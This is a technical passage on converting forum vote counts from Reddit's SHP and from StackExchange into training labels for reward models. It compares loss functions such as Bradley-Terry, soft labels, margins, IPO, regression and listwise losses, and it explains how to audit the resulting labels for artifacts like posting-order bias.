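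A rule that ignores how strongly people feel has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extra weight to intense preferences would help the low-income students in their example, but that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

This defence is sound for ranking answers within the community that voted. It justifies the size of the learned rewards, which still depends on turnout, only if the builder also specifies how large a crowd is voting. It also doesn't cover herding very well, because if one stray early vote could have reversed the result, the label reflects chance as much as the community's judgement. One could reply that reading other people's reactions is part of how a community makes up its mind. Whether that reply works depends on whether herding changes people's preferences permanently or only for the moment, which Stanford's card leaves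 open. The 2013 experiment found that the effect on scores lasted for months, but a score stays high even if the voters later change their minds.

The defence is weakest for a general-purpose assistant, whose users mostly don't belong to the forum. SHP alone pools 18 communities with different standards, and a model trained on all of them learns a blend that none of them voted for. SHP records the subreddit of every pair, so a builder can easily fix part of this by including the subreddit's name in the reward model's input. The model can then learn that voters in askscience and changemyview reward different things, though disagreements within each subreddit remain hidden.

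## Choosing the form of the label and the training loss

After choosing the pairs, the builder decides how much of the vote count the reward model will learn from. A hard label records only the direction of the vote, which turns small majorities into near-certainties. Other labels and losses keep more of the count. In the examples below, comments C and B scored 90 and 40, r_C and r_B are the model's rewards for them, and d = r_C − r_B is the reward gap. The examples ignore Reddit's extra point because it hardly matters at these scores.

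### Hard labels and unbounded gaps

With a hard label, the loss on C over B is

loss = log(1 + exp(−d))

This is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which treats the label as one rater's choice. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but disagreement between raters normally keeps the gap finite. If 100 paid raters compared C and B, and 69 chose C, the loss would be lowest at a gap of log(69/31) = 0.80. Final scores can't supply the 31 opposing labels, because comparing 90 with 40 gives the same winner every time.

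This is why a single thread fails Ford's condition. Pooling threads can keep the gaps finite, but if training stops before the gaps converge, their size depends on the number of training steps and the regularization rather than on the votes.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of how much a single label can distort a fitted model. Three options have true utilities of 1, 0 and 0. The data compares the first two options 1,000 times but the first and third only once. If the third option wins that comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, the fitted model ranks it infinitely far above the first. If it loses, the model ranks it infinitely far below. Almost all pairs in forum data appear only once, but a reward model that shares parameters between posts is less exposed to this problem than the example, which fits each option separately.

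To fix this, they alternate between updating the model and updating the labels. After each pass through the data, the labels move from 0 or 1 towards the model's own predictions, so a pair with little evidence loses most of its influence. The method did better than ordinary training in their simulations and with neural networks.

### Bounding the gap in direct preference optimization

Unbounded gaps are more harmful in DPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where raters always prefer the first of two answers. The Bradley-Terry gap is then infinite, and the best policy never produces the second answer, whatever the value of η, the setting meant to keep the model close to its original version. Small samples cause the same problem. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, three raters will choose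 it unanimously about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

According to Azar and colleagues, ordinary RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it never reaches those infinite values. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of producing the winner rather than the loser. DPO treats ηh as the reward gap. In the form given by the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the IPO loss on one pair is

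loss = (ηh − 1/2)²

The IPO loss is lowest when ηh is 1/2, and a wider gap raises it. With η = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of producing C rather than B by exp(1) = 2.7 and then stops. It would do the same for a win by 91 to 90, since the label is still hard. IPO also does not use the logistic link, so its solution sets gaps in proportion to differences in average win probability, not in log-odds.

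Azar and colleagues tested IPO against DPO only on simple problems with a few fixed options. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) still presents IPO as a remedy for overfitting under Bradley-Terry models. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training language models on HH-RLHF with either DPO or IPO significantly lowered their performance on three unrelated benchmarks, two of them in mathematics. This suggests that a bounded target doesn't prevent every kind of overfitting.

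### Soft labels from vote shares

A soft label gives the model a finite target without abandoning the Bradley-Terry formula. C's share of the two scores is s = 90/130 = 0.69. If σ is the logistic function, the loss becomes

loss = −s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log σ(−d)

The soft-label loss is lowest, at 0.62, when the reward gap d is log(90/40) = 0.81. At a gap of 3 the loss rises to 0.97, so training reduces the gap. The hard-label loss at the same gap is only 0.05.

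A soft label treats the vote share as a preference probability, which requires the conditions of the Poisson derivation, especially equal exposure. If C had twice as many readers as B, the share should have been 45/85 = 0.53. The hard label would still be right, because C would still lead. Moderate differences in exposure therefore affect soft labels more than hard labels, which are wrong only when those differences reverse the order.

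Soft labels reduce the need for a score threshold. A pair with scores of 90 and 89 gets a label of 0.503, which trains the model to give the two answers nearly equal rewards, whereas a label of 1 would push the rewards apart. Soft labels don't remove the bias of the later-comment rule. Suppose two equally good answers split six votes, and the builder keeps the pair only if the later one leads. The later answer's share then averages 0.73, so the model still learns to reward signs that an answer was posted later, though less than it would with a label of 1.

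Kim and colleagues use a more general soft label, σ(γm), where m measures the difference in quality and γ sets how quickly the label approaches 1 as m grows. When γ = 1 and m is the log of the score ratio, the label equals the vote share. A very large γ gives the hard label. They argue that a target below 1 makes the model less prone to overfit. Their SHP experiment supports using graded labels from real votes, but it tested DPO, not reward models.

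*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also trains on the fraction of people who preferred each response, and aims to reproduce that fraction instead of treating disagreement as noise. Its fractions describe preferences between two responses, not forum votes. It uses the squared error (σ(d) − s)², which is also smallest at a gap of 0.81. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction, but squared error can't exceed 1, which seems useful when labels are as noisy as votes.

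### Margins

Another option keeps the hard label and uses the votes to set how far apart the rewards should be. Rosset and colleagues train with

loss = max(0, λ − d), where λ = log10(winner's votes / loser's votes)

For C over B, the margin λ is 0.35. The loss is 0.15 at a reward gap of 0.2 and zero at any gap of 0.35 or more, where the pair has no effect on training. The margin is therefore a minimum gap, whereas a soft label penalizes gaps on either side of its target. This loss assumes that a larger vote ratio means a stronger preference, but it doesn't use the logistic link to convert rewards into probabilities.

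Rosset and colleagues report that this margin worked best, but they don't publish figures for the alternatives they tried. The comparison they do publish doesn't test this margin, because it concerns pairs of answers written by language models, which have no votes. One version of their 7-billion-parameter model gave all of these pairs a constant margin of 0.25, equivalent to a vote ratio of 1.78. The other version set the margin from scores that GPT-4 gave the answers.

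| Test | Constant margin | Margin from GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking StackExchange answers | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Agreement with raters on WebGPT pairs | 59.9 | 61.3 |
| Ranking search passages (MS MARCO) | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Preferring an answer written with sources to one without | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Preferring a merger of the two top answers to the top answer | 99.0 | 59.0 |

The results are mixed. The second version also dropped pairs that GPT-4 scored within 5 points of each other, so the margin may not explain all the changes. The results provide no evidence about margins based on votes.

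A margin can also go inside the logistic loss, as in Meta's Llama 2:

loss = log(1 + exp(m − d))

The margin doesn't limit the gap. With m = 0.81, the loss at a gap of 0.81 is still 0.69, so training continues to widen it. The margin also changes what the rewards mean. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the answer with a worked example won 65 times, which gave that feature a value of 0.62. If every pair carries a margin of 0.81, the best estimate rises to 0.97, although the labels are the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

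Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, move the strength of the preference outside the logarithm:

loss = m × log(1 + exp(−d))

A pair with m = 2 then counts as much as two copies of a pair with m = 1. If all pairs have the same strength, the estimate of 0.62 doesn't change. Wang and colleagues compared these losses on about 7,000 pairs whose raters had said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons, the ordinary loss and the loss with the margin inside the logarithm both scored 91.5, while the scaled loss scored 92.7. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the scaled loss because of this result, again for elicited preferences.

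Those raters had read both responses and stated how strongly they felt. A vote ratio also reflects exposure and chance, so a 1.2-point gain from using stated strengths is weak support for scaling by votes. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) needs only judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, which are less precise. It sets the margin for the stronger preference from the model's current reward gap on the weaker one. Votes could supply these judgments, since C's lead over B (2.25 to 1) is clearly wider than D's (1.5 to 1), but the paper doesn't get them from votes.

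### Regression on a log score

Regression dispenses with pairs and trains the model to predict each answer's log score:

loss = (r_C − log 90)² + (r_B − log 40)²

The targets are 4.50 for C and 3.69 for B, which again differ by 0.81. Log scores aren't comparable across threads, because busy threads have higher scores, but the loss treats them as if they were. Subtracting the thread's average log score removes the effect of traffic that all its comments share. The average in the five-comment thread is 3.69, so C's target becomes 0.81 and B's becomes 0. Comments within a thread still differ in exposure, and scores of zero or less have no logarithm.

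Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, compared regression with pairwise training on Stack Overflow votes. For regression, they divided each answer's votes by the number of answers to the question, clipped the outliers and scaled the result to between −1 and 1. For pairwise training, they instead used log scores much like those of Askell and colleagues, and compared each answer with the question's highest-voted one. Because most questions had only one usable answer, they added 6,872 machine-written answers as poor examples.

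They then used each reward model to train a language model with 125 million parameters. Training was stable with the regression reward, but with the pairwise reward it didn't converge, and the language model began to produce repetitive, incoherent text.

A difference in scale could explain this. On generated answers, the pairwise rewards had a standard deviation of about 1.0, against 0.1 for the regression rewards. If both runs used the same setting to keep the language model near its original version, the pairwise reward had about ten times as much influence on training. Dividing it by ten might have been enough, but Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk don't report trying that.

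They also labeled answers to 100 questions as useful or not, and measured how near the top each reward model ranked the first useful one (1 is best):

| Answers written by | Regression reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.402 | 0.430 |
| Model fine-tuned on Stack Overflow answers | 0.387 | 0.379 |
| Model then trained with the regression reward | 0.430 | 0.353 |

Neither method is consistently better. The researchers did the labeling themselves, the sample is small, and the last row uses answers that had already been trained to suit the regression reward. The experiment excluded all questions and answers containing code.

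Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on elicited data. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, about the same as the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch (92.7). Starting Bradley-Terry training from the regression model raised the score to 93.7. They also found that converting individual ratings into pairs worked comparatively poorly. One reason may be that when two responses had the same rating, raters who compared them still preferred one 45.5% of the time. Forum votes are closer to individual ratings than to comparisons, so these results modestly favor regression.

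### A listwise loss

A listwise loss uses all the scores in a post at once. If U_i is the number of upvotes on comment i, the loss is

loss = −Σ_i U_i log(exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j))

Under the Poisson derivation with equal exposure, this is the exact likelihood of how the upvotes divide among the comments. The five comments have 314 points in total, and the best fit gives A 38%, C 29%, D 19%, B 13% and E 1%. The gap between C and B is again 0.81. Each score enters the loss once, so an error in A's score isn't repeated across four separate labels.

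With a list, the builder can't drop the preference for A over E while keeping the one for C over B. The fit puts A above E by log 30 = 3.40, although much of that gap comes from E's five-hour delay. Restricting each list to comments posted close together in time would reduce this problem.

A builder who trusts the order of the comments but not the vote counts can use the *Plackett-Luce model*, which gives a listwise loss for rankings. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the general form of the Bradley-Terry model. It calculates the probability of a ranking by multiplying the chance that A comes first among all five comments by the chance that C comes first among the remaining four, and so on down the list. With one ranking per post, the gaps between the comments' fitted scores are again unbounded.

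### Four to two against 400 to 200

Scores of 4 to 2 and 400 to 200 have the same ratio, but the estimated log ratio has a standard error of 0.87 in the first case and 0.087 in the second. Most of these losses don't use that difference.

| Label or loss | Best gap for 90 to 40 | 4 to 2 compared with 400 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | None, wider is always better | Same label |
| Soft label (vote share) | 0.81 | Same label, 0.67 |
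| Rosset and colleagues' margin | Anything from 0.35 up | Same margin, 0.30 |
| Log-score regression | 0.81 | Same gap, 0.69, but the busier pair's targets are 4.6 higher |
| Listwise loss with counts | 0.81 | The busier pair has 100 times the weight |

Multiplying the soft-label loss by the number of votes would also give the pair with more votes 100 times the weight. That would be correct if voters were independent, but herding means they aren't, and a few huge posts could dominate training, so it makes sense to cap the weight. Shrinkage is a gentler method. Adding 10 to each count, as in the threshold calculation, changes the two labels to 0.54 and 0.66 and keeps the pairs equally weighted.

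### Turning each pair into two verdicts

Askell and colleagues instead discarded more information. They drew their StackExchange pairs with the log bins, then replaced each pair with two new comparisons. If C was preferred to B, the model learns to score C higher with the word "GOOD" in front of it than with "BAD", and to score B higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD". Each comparison contains only one answer, so the method assumes that winning or losing a pair is evidence of an answer's general quality, regardless of its opponent.

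One comparison used the two forms for preliminary training before fine-tuning on other preference data. On average, the good-or-bad form led to accuracy about 5 percentage points higher after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points higher after 5,000, but results varied considerably. The training data also included Wikipedia edits, and several of the final tasks had right-or-wrong answers, which may have favored this form.

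The result surprised some of the team. They think the model learns a detailed ranking from ordinary pairs, which fine-tuning has to undo when the new task ranks things differently. A division into good and bad is less rigid, so fine-tuning has less to undo.

To test this, they ranked 676 two-letter symbols at random and trained four models on versions of the ranking scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. They trained a fifth model only on which symbols belonged to the top half. They then trained all five on the original ranking. The more scrambled a model's first ranking was, the more examples it needed, and beyond a certain point it did worse than a model with no preliminary training. The fifth model did about as well as one first trained on a moderately scrambled ranking. Coarse labels are therefore the safer preparation unless the detailed ranking resembles the final task, in which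 case the ranking is better.

Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on Reddit pairs with the pairwise loss alone helped at first, but the model eventually did worse than one that had skipped this stage. Adding an ordinary language-modeling loss on the preferred text fixed the problem. They suspect that the pairwise loss alone lets a model rely on trivial features such as length, and that also having to predict the text forces it to learn more substantial ones.

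## Checking the finished labels

A reward model will learn any regular pattern in its labels, whether it comes from readers' preferences or from a fault in the conversion. Bad labels are therefore hard to notice during training, and the builder has to test them directly. The simplest tests need only the dataset and a few lines of code, so it makes sense to run them before training.

### Recomputing labels from scores and times

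Every label should follow from the two scores and the two posting times. This is easy to verify for SHP, because Stanford includes all four values in every record.

| Quantity | What SHP should show | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred comment's score minus the other's | Positive in every pair | Reversed labels, or scores attached to the wrong comments |
| Preferred comment's posting time minus the other's | Never negative | A reversed time condition |
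| Share of pairs won by the comment listed first | About 50% | Winners listed first, which a model that reads both comments can exploit |
| Posts in both training and test data | None | A split by pair instead of by post |

In the five-comment thread, a program that keeps eight pairs instead of two has followed the reversed wording in the data card.

Recomputing the labels can't detect a correct label on the wrong text. If a sorting error moves every comment's text down one row but leaves the scores in place, all the labels still match the scores. To catch this, the builder can look up a few dozen comments by ID and compare the texts. SHP's texts won't match exactly, because Stanford expanded abbreviations such as "CMV" and kept only the visible text of links.

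### Phrases that give the label away

A list of the phrases that differ most in frequency between winners and losers can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. An example comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which builds and audits a collection of 2.8 million texts with labels from votes, editors and other judges. One part contains stories from r/WritingPrompts, labeled high if they score at least 10 and low otherwise.

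High-scoring stories were on average 1.30 times as long as low-scoring ones, so Spangher and colleagues balanced the two groups by length, which brought the ratio to 1.004. They also removed duplicates. But 1,957 of the low-scoring texts, about 4% of that group, were notices that a submission had been removed. The word sequence "reddit com r", which comes from links in such notices, appeared 10,834 times in the low group and 2,126 times in the high group. The researchers admit that a table of the three-word phrases whose counts differed most between the groups would have exposed the problem immediately.

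Deleting the notices left another imbalance in place. Markers showing that the author had edited the story appear in 1,439 of the 48,040 high-scoring stories and 866 of the 48,040 low-scoring ones. Authors tend to add to a story after it becomes popular, so here the votes affected the text. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to score a story higher for having an "Edit:" line.

Overall accuracy would not reveal this fault. Of the stories with an edit marker, 62% are in the high group, but only 2.4% of all stories have one. A rule that labeled those stories high and guessed on the rest would be right 50.3% of the time. It is therefore better to measure each suspicious sign only on the texts that contain it.

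Spangher and colleagues removed edit markers and thanks for awards from a separate set of Reddit jokes before assigning labels. In their set of answers from StackExchange's mathematics site, words such as "added" and "edit" still strongly predicted a high score after several rounds of balancing. Deleting only the marker leaves the added text in place, so restoring the earlier version is safer where the site keeps one.

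### What high-or-low labels can't show about pairs

The labels in this audit describe single texts, so its figures don't apply directly to preference pairs. Two stories with scores of 12 and 3,000 are both labeled high, although many recipes would turn them into a preference pair. Every story in *LitBench* has at least 10 upvotes, so nearly all of them would be labeled high. *LitBench* draws on the same subreddit as the audited dataset, but it compares popular stories with each other rather than separating them from the rest.

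Another weakness of high-or-low labels is that a model may predict a story's label from its prompt, since some prompts attract more readers than others. On the mathematics site, a model that read only the question ranked a random high-scoring answer above a random low-scoring one 65% of the time (an AUC of 0.65). Careful balancing lowered the AUC to 0.47, about chance. Pairs from a single thread avoid this problem because both answers have the same question, so the question alone can't reveal the winner.

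In the audit, the prompt appeared to account for 48% of the uncertainty about the label among prompts with at least two stories. Much of that figure is probably an artifact of small groups, since these prompts average only 2.6 stories each. With two stories per prompt, even labels assigned by coin toss would appear 50% explained, because both stories get the same label half the time. The researchers were still right to keep all stories from a prompt together in either the training set or the test set.

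### Predicting the winner from length or order

A simple baseline picks the longer answer in every pair. On a test set the size of LitBench's, with 2,480 pairs, chance alone would shift this baseline's accuracy about one percentage point either side of 50%, or somewhat more because the same stories appear in several pairs. An accuracy of 60% would be a real effect.

Length can still be a legitimate signal, since a longer answer may explain more. To see whether the conversion made longer answers win more often, the builder can count how often the longer answer was also the later one among the pairs from before the time correction. If this was true of 60% of them, the later-comment rule would make the longer answer win about 60% of the surviving pairs, even if voters ignored length. An excess over 60% would need another explanation, such as readers' tastes.

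Posting order gives a second baseline. In 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on the mathematics site, Spangher and colleagues found that the earlier answer scored higher 67.3% of the time, while the longer answer scored higher only 52.9% of the time. Among pairs whose scores differed by at least 5, the earlier answer scored higher 76.4% of the time. Some early answers are probably better, but requiring a larger lead before correcting for time may increase the dataset's time bias.

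The order baseline is useless on pairs that have passed the later-comment rule, because the later answer wins all of them. What matters there is how much of the order a model can infer from the text. The builder can measure this in three steps:

1. Take all pairs from one set of threads, before any filter has looked at their scores.
2. Train a small model to predict which of the two texts came later, without showing it the votes.
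3. Apply it to the finished pairs from other threads and count how often its "later" answer is the labeled winner.

If the small model picks the winner 62% of the time, signs of lateness alone can produce 62% accuracy. A reward model that reaches 65% on the same pairs may have learned little beyond those signs.

The same test works on a trained reward model if the builder has kept some of the discarded pairs. The test should use pairs posted within a few minutes of each other, where a head start matters least. If the reward model picks the winner in 75% of the pairs that the later answer won but only 50% of the pairs that the earlier answer won, it is probably scoring answers higher for being later.

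Other details can predict votes. Spangher and colleagues assembled a set of link posts and predicted whether each would score high or low from facts such as the posting hour, the linked website and the author's number of posts. These predictions reached an AUC of 0.844 without using the text. Balancing the data on these facts reduced the AUC to 0.508.

### Testing what a trained model reads

Scrambling the words of every answer destroys its argument but preserves its length, vocabulary and punctuation. Spangher and colleagues use this to test individual scoring criteria. If a criterion called "clear reasoning" still separates high from low scores after scrambling, it must be measuring something other than reasoning. A builder can run the same test on a reward model. A small drop in accuracy would suggest that the model relies on word choice and other surface features. Some of these features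 may be legitimate, such as whether an answer names a specific law.

In the r/WritingPrompts data, the researchers trained a model on the full text and then removed the influence of up to 70 features they judged irrelevant to quality. The AUC fell from 0.79 towards 0.73, so about a fifth of the model's advantage over chance came from these features, even after the researchers had cleaned the data. The exact share depends on their choice of features, which they made with a language model's help.

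The checks also need testing. Spangher and colleagues planted a footnote mark on 55% of high-scoring jokes and 15% of low-scoring ones, and their audit found it every time. A builder can plant a similar mark in a copy of the dataset. If the phrase list misses it, the list probably misses real artifacts too.

### Accuracy by score ratio and number of votes

A single accuracy figure depends heavily on which pairs are in the test set. Suppose a model is correct on 60% of pairs with a score ratio below 2 and on 80% of the rest. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, the model's accuracy is 70%. Dropping the pairs with a ratio below 2 raises accuracy to 80% without any change to the model. Stanford's data card therefore recommends plotting accuracy against the score ratio.

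Splitting the results by number of votes also helps. The table shows how often a model that always picked the better answer would agree with the label. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for 4 upvotes to 2, including equal exposure and independent voters.

| Score ratio | About 20 votes | About 200 votes | About 2,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
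| 2 | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These limits are generous, since they assume that answers often differ widely in quality. A good reward model should start near 50% in the top left cell and improve towards the bottom right. Two departures from this pattern indicate trouble:

- **Accuracy hardly changes across the table.** The model has probably learned something unrelated to the strength of the votes.
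- **Accuracy is too high for close pairs.** If a model is right about 70% of pairs with 11 upvotes to 10, it is predicting labels that are mostly luck. It must have found some other clue to the winner.

The second sign is clearest for pairs posted close together. Under the later-comment rule, an answer that wins by 11 to 10 may have had far fewer readers, so its label can be more reliable than it looks in the table.

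### Calibration against vote shares

If the model is meant to predict the strength of a preference as well as its direction, the builder should also check its calibration. A model is well calibrated if outcomes it gives a probability of 0.70 happen about 70% of the time. For vote data, the builder converts each reward gap into a probability with the logistic function, groups pairs with similar predictions, and compares the average prediction in each group with the average vote share of the answers the model favors.

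The rule for selecting test pairs should not depend on which answer won. For example, it could select pairs whose answers appeared within minutes of each other. Pairs that have passed the later-comment rule are unsuitable because that rule inflates the winners' average share.

A model trained on soft labels fails this check if pairs with a predicted probability of 0.70 have an average vote share of, say, 0.58. In that case, its reward gaps are too wide. A model trained on hard labels should look overconfident even if training went perfectly. In the earlier example of 20 voters, it correctly learns a probability of 0.86 for H, but H's average vote share is 0.60.

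Dividing every reward gap by 4.4 would correct that example, because the log-odds are 1.78 for the label and 0.41 for a single vote. But the right divisor depends on turnout. It would be about 7.5 for the history forum, which has 60 votes per pair, and 2.7 for the baking forum, which has 6. A builder should therefore check calibration separately for each community.

Good calibration shows only that the model reproduces the votes. If herding or unequal exposure distorted the vote shares, a well-calibrated model reproduces that distortion too.

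### What the published accuracy figures measured

The best-known results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

Stanford reports that a FLAN-T5-xl model, fine-tuned on all of SHP's training data, predicts 72% to 73% of the test labels. Accuracy on individual subreddits ranges from 65% to 80%. These figures exclude examples too long for the model's input limit. Stanford also released two models trained on SHP together with the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The version with 3 billion parameters reached 72.8% and the one with 780 million reached 72.0%. The larger model's small gain could mean that label noise was already limiting accuracy, though two models are too few to establish that.

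Models transferred poorly between unrelated subreddits, for example from cooking to car repair. This makes SHP less useful for training a general reward model, but it is mildly reassuring about the labels. If the labels had a flaw common to every subreddit, such as favoring late-sounding answers, a model that learned it in one subreddit should predict votes better in the others too. Good transfer would therefore have been a reason to check what the winning answers in different subreddits had in common.

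Rosset and colleagues compared their models with a length baseline. The ranking scores below range from 0 to 100, with higher scores when the best answer appears nearer the top of the list.

| Method | StackExchange ranking | Accuracy on WebGPT pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 15.0 | 56.7% |
| Model trained only on upvotes | 31.2 | 51.1% |
| Hugging Face's StackExchange reward model | 26.8 | 56.1% |

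The ranking test wasn't a fair measure of the upvote-only model's ability to rank answers by usefulness. Each list contained an average of 3.6 real answers and about 40 off-topic ones, which the model had never learned to recognize. Its score of 31.2 therefore reflects both how well it spotted off-topic answers and how well it ranked the real ones, and the votes were supposed to teach only the second skill. Ranking by length, which can't identify off-topic answers either, scored 15.0, only a little above the roughly 10 that a random order would get. Ranking the real answers alone would have been a better test of the vote labels.

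On the machine-written WebGPT answers, the upvote-only model did worse than a baseline that always picks the longer answer. Hugging Face's model, which also learned from StackExchange votes and has about 30 times as many parameters, only matched that baseline. Both results suggest that builders should test a vote-trained model on the kind of text it will score, though neither shows that the labels were wrong for StackExchange.

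LitBench reports 78% accuracy for both its best Bradley-Terry model and a model trained to name the better story directly. The strongest judge without special training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and smaller open models scored 58% to 66%. Because the finished test set is balanced for length, a preference for longer stories can't account for the 78%. The test stories all date from 2023 or later and the training stories from before 2023, so no story appears in both sets.

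Both sets still follow the later-comment rule, however. The trained models' five-point lead over Claude could therefore come partly from recognizing late stories.

### Why held-out accuracy can't validate the rule

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model has learned the labeling rule, not whether the rule reflects what people prefer. If someone labeled the longer answer in every pair as the preferred one, a model trained on those labels would soon predict almost all the held-out ones, even though the labels contain no information about preference beyond length.

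High accuracy can even be a sign of worse labels. Suppose two datasets each have 30% of their labels wrong. If the errors in the first are random, a model that always recognizes the better answer agrees with 70% of the labels. If the errors in the second all favor answers that sound as if they were posted late, a model that learns both quality and lateness could predict nearly every label. The second dataset gives higher accuracy, but its errors do more harm because the model reproduces them in its rewards.

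As with LitBench's filters, a test set made with one rule favors the model trained on that rule, and adding a second test set may not help. A builder could train one model on pairs from the later-comment rule and another on pairs posted close together, then test both models on both kinds of label. Suppose each model wins on its own kind, by 76% to 66% on the later-comment labels and by 70% to 62% on the others. These results would show that the rules differ, but not which is better. If one model won on both kinds, that would be stronger evidence for its rule, though both rules rely on the same votes and any herding in them.

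### Asking people to judge a blind sample

Checking the finished labels requires judgments that don't come from votes. The builder draws a random sample of pairs and shows judges each question with its two answers in random order. The judges don't see scores, dates or authors, and each chooses the more useful answer. If the sample has 400 pairs from different threads and the judges agree with 70% of the labels, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

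Agreement of 62% may sound poor, but judges make mistakes too. If every pair has one better answer and each judge independently finds it with probability a, two judges agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement on 68% of pairs therefore implies that a = 0.8. If a share q of the labels is correct, a judge agrees with a label with probability

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6q

Agreement of 62% then gives q = 0.70, meaning the labels would be right about 70% of the time, a little less often than a single judge. This estimate is rough because neither answer is better in some pairs and judges may share biases.

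The labels have failed if people's agreement with them stays near 50%, or if it doesn't rise with the score ratio and the number of votes. It's also worth sampling discarded pairs in which the two answers were posted close together and the earlier one won. If people agree with the votes on these pairs as often as on the kept pairs, the later-comment rule has thrown away good labels.

Rosset and colleagues ran a similar human check before training. They asked people about each type of pair in their data and dropped pairs when people preferred the supposed winner less than 70% of the time. A minimum like this could apply to each range of score ratios in a vote dataset.

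LitBench's human study tested its reward model on new stories. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each. Forty-six online workers from the US and UK then compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41%. The paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on this task.

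This is evidence that the reward model learned something that people outside Reddit also value, and that what it learned applies to machine-written stories. The effect is modest, given that the workers were comparing the model's top choice with its bottom one. The paper describes the study as a validation of the dataset, but the workers didn't judge the Reddit pairs. The researchers read 50 of those pairs themselves and described why the winners had won, though they found some stories difficult to tell apart. They don't report how often they would have chosen the same winner without knowing the label.
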